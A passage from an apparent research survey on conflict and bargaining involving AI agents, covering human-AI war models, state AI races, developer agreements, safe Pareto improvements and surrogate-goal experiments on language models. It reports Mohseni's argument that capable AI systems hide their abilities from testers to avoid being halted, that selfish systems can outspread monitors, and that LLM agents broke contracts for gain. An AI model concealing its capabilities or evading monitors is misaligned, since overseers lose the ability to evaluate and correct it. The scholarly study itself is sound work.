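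A war between humans and AI systems might be hard to limit once it began. Human armies sometimes spare civilians or avoid certain weapons because each side expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Because mutual restraint is already an equilibrium, this is a problem of equilibrium selection, although Goldstein calls it a commitment problem.

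Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and increasing trade between AI systems and people. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect.

One objection is that AI systems from rival companies may never act as a single party, and people might fight on several sides. Goldstein answers that AI systems could gradually learn to act together, beginning with something like a strike, and that a civil war would not require an AI government. His arguments give reasons to think war is more likely than it would otherwise be, but they don't show how likely it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related danger, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to try to shut it down.

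### A peace that leaves people worse off

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares a peaceful bargain between humans and AI with life before AI instead of with war. A bargain only has to give each side more than it would get if talks failed, so even a deal that avoids war may leave people worse off than they were before AI.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as before. Suppose also that the AI does not care about people but needs their help for some of its output. If it could produce 80 per cent of its total output without them, it would give up at most 20 per cent of the resources to keep their help. Both sides may prefer this deal to a fight, but people would be worse off than before AI because they would get less than the quarter they need.

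Mohseni also gives a reason to doubt that capable systems would be open about themselves. If people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning system may gain by hiding its abilities, as long as hiding them takes little effort and is hard to detect. Mohseni proves that, under certain conditions, every highly capable system hides its abilities in equilibrium. In that equilibrium, concealment is not evidence of bad intentions, and testing a system gives no information about how capable it is.

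Competition could also weaken alignment. If AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, a system that shares nothing with people has an advantage over one that gives them 25 per cent. Suppose monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 40 per cent of the resources of those they catch. The selfish systems still keep 80 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent for the systems that share, so they spread faster.

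These results depend on Mohseni's assumptions that, as AI systems improve, they will need people less and people will be less able to do them serious harm. Mohseni also accepts that an AI system that could get everything it wanted elsewhere might leave people alone. They would be worse off only if the system wanted resources that people were using.

### States that race each other

An AI race could also cause a war between states, even if every AI system obeyed its government. Suppose states A and B are disputing a prize worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. They would have even chances in a war today, which would reduce each side's payoff by 1. If there is no war, B will build superintelligence first and can then take the whole prize from next year onwards.

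War today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to A. Peace is worth at most 1 to A, even if B hands over this year's entire prize. Both would prefer an even split of everything, worth 5 each, but nothing can enforce that split once B is dominant, so A attacks.

The argument assumes that superintelligence brings lasting dominance, which A might prevent by building its own soon afterwards. It also depends on how much damage war would do to A. If the damage exceeded 4, as it might in a nuclear war, A would do better to accept this year's prize and risk being dominated later.

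More capable AI could help if B's systems refused to be used against other countries and A could check this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state might make such assurances credible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave, but current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. Proving to another country that an AI system has a given property also involves unsolved technical problems.

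*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states need not race, because self-interest could drive them towards a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible if winning the race would be dangerous for the winner too. The race would then be a Stag Hunt instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each state would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

Each state would then need good evidence that the other was holding back. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), every party would want assurance that the others have no secret projects. The paper also warns that some developments in AI would make reliable monitoring impossible, so states may have only a limited time to reach such an agreement.

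## Designs meant to limit the damage

Even with a moratorium on superintelligence, companies would keep deploying less powerful AI agents, which may meet counterparts with different norms, beliefs or commitments. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent such mismatches or to limit the damage when they happen.

### Agreements between developers

In 2020 Clifton described the release of AI agents as a game between their developers. Each developer's only move is to choose a learning algorithm, which determines an agent's next action from everything it has observed. The developers release their agents at the same time, and the agents then act for them indefinitely. The agents are in equilibrium if no developer could do better in the long run by releasing a different agent while the others kept theirs.

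This game has many equilibria. Clifton gives the example of an uneven game of Chicken, played repeatedly. When player 1 stands firm and player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. With the roles reversed, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. Taking turns gives them averages of 1.75 and 0.5. Their averages are equal, at about 0.9, if player 2 stands firm twelve times for every seven times player 1 does. Agents trained separately for different patterns could punish each other. Even developers who agree on a principle of fairness may have to agree on more than that, because different sets of agents can satisfy the same principle.

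The simplest solution is for the developers to build one agent together. They could also keep separate agents but coordinate the design of all of them, so that each agent maximises an agreed measure of joint welfare and punishes any agent that does not. A more modest agreement would cover only high-stakes encounters. It would specify how to score the fairness of proposals, how to punish an agent that rejects the fairest one, and how to set the probabilities that both sides use.

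Shared probabilities would help in the earlier threat example, where the threatener thought the target's estimate was 30 per cent but it was 10. The target has a reason to understate its estimate, so Clifton suggests that developers agree on a formula for finding the probability that best fits the evidence both agents have seen. Suppose both have seen 50 similar threats, of which 6 were real, and the formula gives 12 per cent. Both then know that the target will refuse, so the threatener has no reason to commit itself. A shared estimate above 20 per cent would still let the threatener extort the target. The formula also requires evidence that both sides accept as relevant, and Clifton leaves open how agents would decide when to use it.

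The model assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its developer values. It also does not address how to get developers to describe their values honestly, although a developer might get better terms by exaggerating what it stands to lose.

Shah objected that developers able to coordinate this fully could simply deploy one agent. Others in the same discussion replied that separate agents avoid a single point of failure and keep one party from gaining too much power. The objection is also weaker against the modest agreement, which settles only a few rules. But even that agreement requires rivals to negotiate before they release their agents, and it does nothing about a developer that stays out.

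### Improvements that need no forecast

Parties who can sign binding contracts may still disagree about what would happen without one. If each player in Chicken expects the other to yield, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who yields. A player who privately expects to lose also has a reason to claim otherwise. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how agents play that leave every party at least as well off as default play would, whatever that turns out to be.

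*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never choose it without a contract. But the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and the players can share it under a contract.

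| | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stand firm** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 stands firm, player 2 yields** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields, player 2 stands firm** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both yield** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement game, each player writes "firm" or "yield", and the contract turns the two words into real moves and payments. If player 1 writes "firm" and player 2 writes "yield", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 3, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "firm", a lottery makes them clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both yield, for an average payoff of −2 each.

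Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same. In both games, a player should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is less than one-sixth. If the players approach both games the same way, neither can lose by switching to the second, and they don't have to agree on what would have happened in the first.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to someone who chooses a game for others to play and who doesn't know which equilibrium they will reach. The assumption is reasonable for agents that respond only to payoffs, but it may fail for others. In Parravano and Poulsen's laboratory game, for example, the size of the stakes alone sometimes changed how people played.

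There may also be several safe improvements that favour different players, so the players have to choose among them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that side payments make improvements available in more games but tend to make this choice harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé use program games to look for safe improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Suppose A and B can settle on 60 for A and 40 for B, or on 40 for A and 60 for B. If they clash, each gets 10. They could also accept a wasteful compromise that gives each 40. In the simplest version of the design, A's program works as follows:

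1. It has a default, which is to insist on 60, and a rule that names an improvement for any bad outcome.
2. It reads B's program. If B's program cannot renegotiate, A's program plays its default.
3. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults. Here both would insist on 60 and get 10 each.
4. It checks which improvement B's program names. If both name 40 each, they carry it out. If they name different improvements, they clash as before.

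A does better than before if both programs name the same improvement, and the same as before if B's program names a different one or cannot renegotiate. This argument requires A to be certain that B's program would not punish A's program for being willing to renegotiate. A must also choose to include renegotiation when it makes no difference to A's expected payoff. Each program has to be the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong, so the programs don't have to be in equilibrium.

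But A's program might specify 60/40 as its improvement while B's specifies 40/60, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program submit a list of acceptable outcomes. If the lists overlap, a rule picks a shared outcome, but never one that both sides like less than another shared outcome. A can keep 60/40 on its list and add every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. If B does the same in reverse, both lists include 40/40. These additions carry little risk for A, because none of them gives B more than B's worst efficient settlement.

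A's list must also depend on B's program. Suppose that with B's program, A would otherwise get 50 and B would get 30. If A's list included 40/40 regardless of B's program, the rule might pick that instead, and A would get 10 less. A's program therefore adds only outcomes that are at least as good for A as what A would have got without them.

With these lists, each side is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which here is 40. The guarantee also requires A to be certain that B will not respond to A's longer list by removing outcomes that A likes. Finally, the rule for choosing an outcome must never leave either side worse off when the overlap gains outcomes that both like at least as much as the previous result.

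DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that their conditions cannot guarantee more than this, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and must improve the outcome every time. Suppose compromises between 40/40 and the efficient settlements are possible. If A thinks B will probably concede almost everything by the last round, A does best by conceding very little in each round. If B thinks the same about A, both finish only slightly above 40.

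The guarantee is also worth only as much to each agent as that agent's worst efficient settlement. If A and B could divide 100 in any way, giving everything to either one would be efficient, so the guarantee would be worth zero to each, less than the 10 each gets from a clash.

The programs must also be able to read each other's code, and the players must know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé suggest that similar commitments could work outside this setting, for example if countries passed climate laws that took effect only when other countries passed suitable laws of their own.

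### Whether cheaper conflict invites tougher demands

Renegotiation cannot hurt A and B if their demands stay the same. But parties who know that a clash will harm them less may demand more. Suppose that if neither A nor B insists on 60, they toss a coin to choose between the two settlements, so each gets 50 on average. The table shows what one party gets.

| | Other gives way | Other insists, no renegotiation | Other insists, with renegotiation |
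|---|---|---|---|
| **Insist on 60** | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| **Give way** | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Without renegotiation, a party should insist only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to give way. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each insists a quarter of the time and averages 47.5. With renegotiation, insisting is never worse than giving way and is sometimes better. If both therefore insist every time, each gets 40, which is less than in that equilibrium but still much more than if they had always clashed.

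DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé do not study how demands would change. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni says that safe improvements can reduce the damage from conflict without shifting bargaining power. In this example, neither side gains power over the other, but both have more reason to be tough.

The replacement version of Chicken avoids this problem by changing all the payoffs in proportion, but the same method can't help A and B. Both their settlements already use the full 100, so any improvement must leave the payoffs of 60 and 40 unchanged. A proportional change that keeps both numbers fixed also leaves the 10 unchanged.

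Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside investor. Applied to A and B, with payoffs in dollars, their scheme would have the parties sign a contract covering the case where both insist. Instead of clashing, they would carry out one of the settlements, pay the investor $80 and keep $10 each, so insisting would be as risky as before. In return, the investor would pay them a fixed sum in advance. If each insists a quarter of the time, both insist one time in sixteen, so the investor's claim is worth $5 on average. If the investor pays that much and they share it equally, each party's average rises from $47.50 to $50.

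The investor must have no influence over the bargaining. A and B must not commit to their demands before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must not learn the price until they have finished bargaining, because it would reveal how likely the investor thinks a clash is. Even then, it is hard to imagine using the scheme for a war, since the parties would have to hand over enough money to hurt them as much as fighting would.

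### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is something harmless that a principal tells an agent to protect, so that others will threaten it instead of what the principal values. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has told his AI agent to object to Alice burning $100 as much as to her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money. This threat is just as likely to work and would cost her the same to carry out, but if the agent refuses and she does so, Bob is unharmed.

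Alice has no reason to object, because her chance of getting what she wants does not change. She would have been worse off if Bob had committed to refusing all threats. Bob also doesn't need to judge how strong her position is, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone.

However, Alice has no particular reason to switch threats either. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the business. But if Alice did not know about the surrogate goal, she would then be more likely to carry out the harmful threat.

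Alice also has to believe that the agent will sometimes give up the market to stop her from burning her own money. Bob would prefer the agent to ignore such threats, and if Alice suspects that it will, she will go back to the advertisements.

Another difficulty is private information. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive one threat is relative to the other. Suppose Alice would never run the advertisements, because she fears being sued, but would happily risk $100 of her own money. The surrogate goal would then expose Bob to a threat she would not otherwise have made.

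Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat as often as it had originally given in to the first. They compared an instruction in the prompt, extra training on examples, and a procedure with three separate steps:

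1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh session that does not mention surrogate goals, it responds to the rewritten scenario.

Separating the steps keeps the model from detecting that the real threat is harmless. Extra training matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step procedure was just behind, and the simple instruction was much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while extra training changed them by about 9. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it often refused to rewrite the threats.

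In early trials, models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, even without a surrogate goal, so the researchers had to instruct them not to give in to the pointless ones. An agent that cannot tell which threats matter is a poor candidate for a surrogate goal. The experiment tested only the target's responses, so it does not show whether an AI threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

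### Firm commitments with a way out

A simpler precaution is the fallback Clifton suggests for incompatible commitments. It can have several tiers. A and B could each begin by insisting on 60. If those demands clashed, they could negotiate again with a mediator, and if that failed, they could toss a coin between the two settlements. A party whose last tier is to fight can still cause a conflict. A dependable lower tier also makes it safer to be stubborn in the tier above, as renegotiation did.

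Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable could limit that stubbornness. Suppose B thinks 50 each is fair, but A insists on 60. B would then refuse just often enough that A expects to average slightly less than 50. How often B must refuse depends on how much A would lose in a clash.

| What A gets from a clash | How often B must refuse |
|---|---|
| **−940** | Just over 1% of the time |
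| **10** | Just over 20% of the time |
| **40, after renegotiation** | Just over 50% of the time |

When a clash would be disastrous, B rarely needs to refuse. According to Clifton, agents that use the rule behave inefficiently but still avoid catastrophic conflict. When renegotiation limits the damage from a clash, B has to refuse more often, but it loses nothing by refusing because it gets 40 either way. The rule and renegotiation therefore work well together, provided A knows about B's rule before it commits.

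Clifton also proposes guidance for the people who oversee early AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. The aim is to keep a system from making a disastrous commitment before anyone has thought carefully about bargaining.

Many of these designs require agents to make credible commitments, so Clifton's warning that partial gains in credibility may encourage threats applies to them. Suppose half of all targets yield if they think a threat is at least 20 per cent likely to be real, and the rest only if they think it is at least 60 per cent likely. If targets put the likelihood at 10 per cent, nobody yields and threats are useless. At 30 per cent, half the targets yield, which may be enough to make threats worthwhile, and threateners who have bound themselves must punish those who refuse. At 70 per cent, everyone yields and nobody has to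 carry out a threat, so the damage is greatest at intermediate credibility.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The surrogate-goal experiment appears to be the only published test from these years of AI agents using the designs in this section. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes and calculated how often a safe improvement existed, but no agents played them. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) outlines tests of whether models reason or act in ways that would block safe improvements, but this work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) classes its research on safe improvements as conceptual, not empirical.

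Experiments with ordinary contracts suggest that language models would need help to use conditional commitments. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, models told only to maximise their own payoff did not negotiate terms for different contingencies on their own, and they did not reliably keep their contracts. Prompts that forbade cheating, or said the parties would meet again, made them much more reliable but lowered their earnings, because much of their advantage had come from breaking agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents writing their own contracts did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

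Renegotiation can also undermine a promise. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied trades in which one party has to invest first and the other can then press for better terms. In an experiment with people, a renegotiable option contract had encouraged investment, but it did not protect the investor when both parties were AI agents. A suitably priced option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game.
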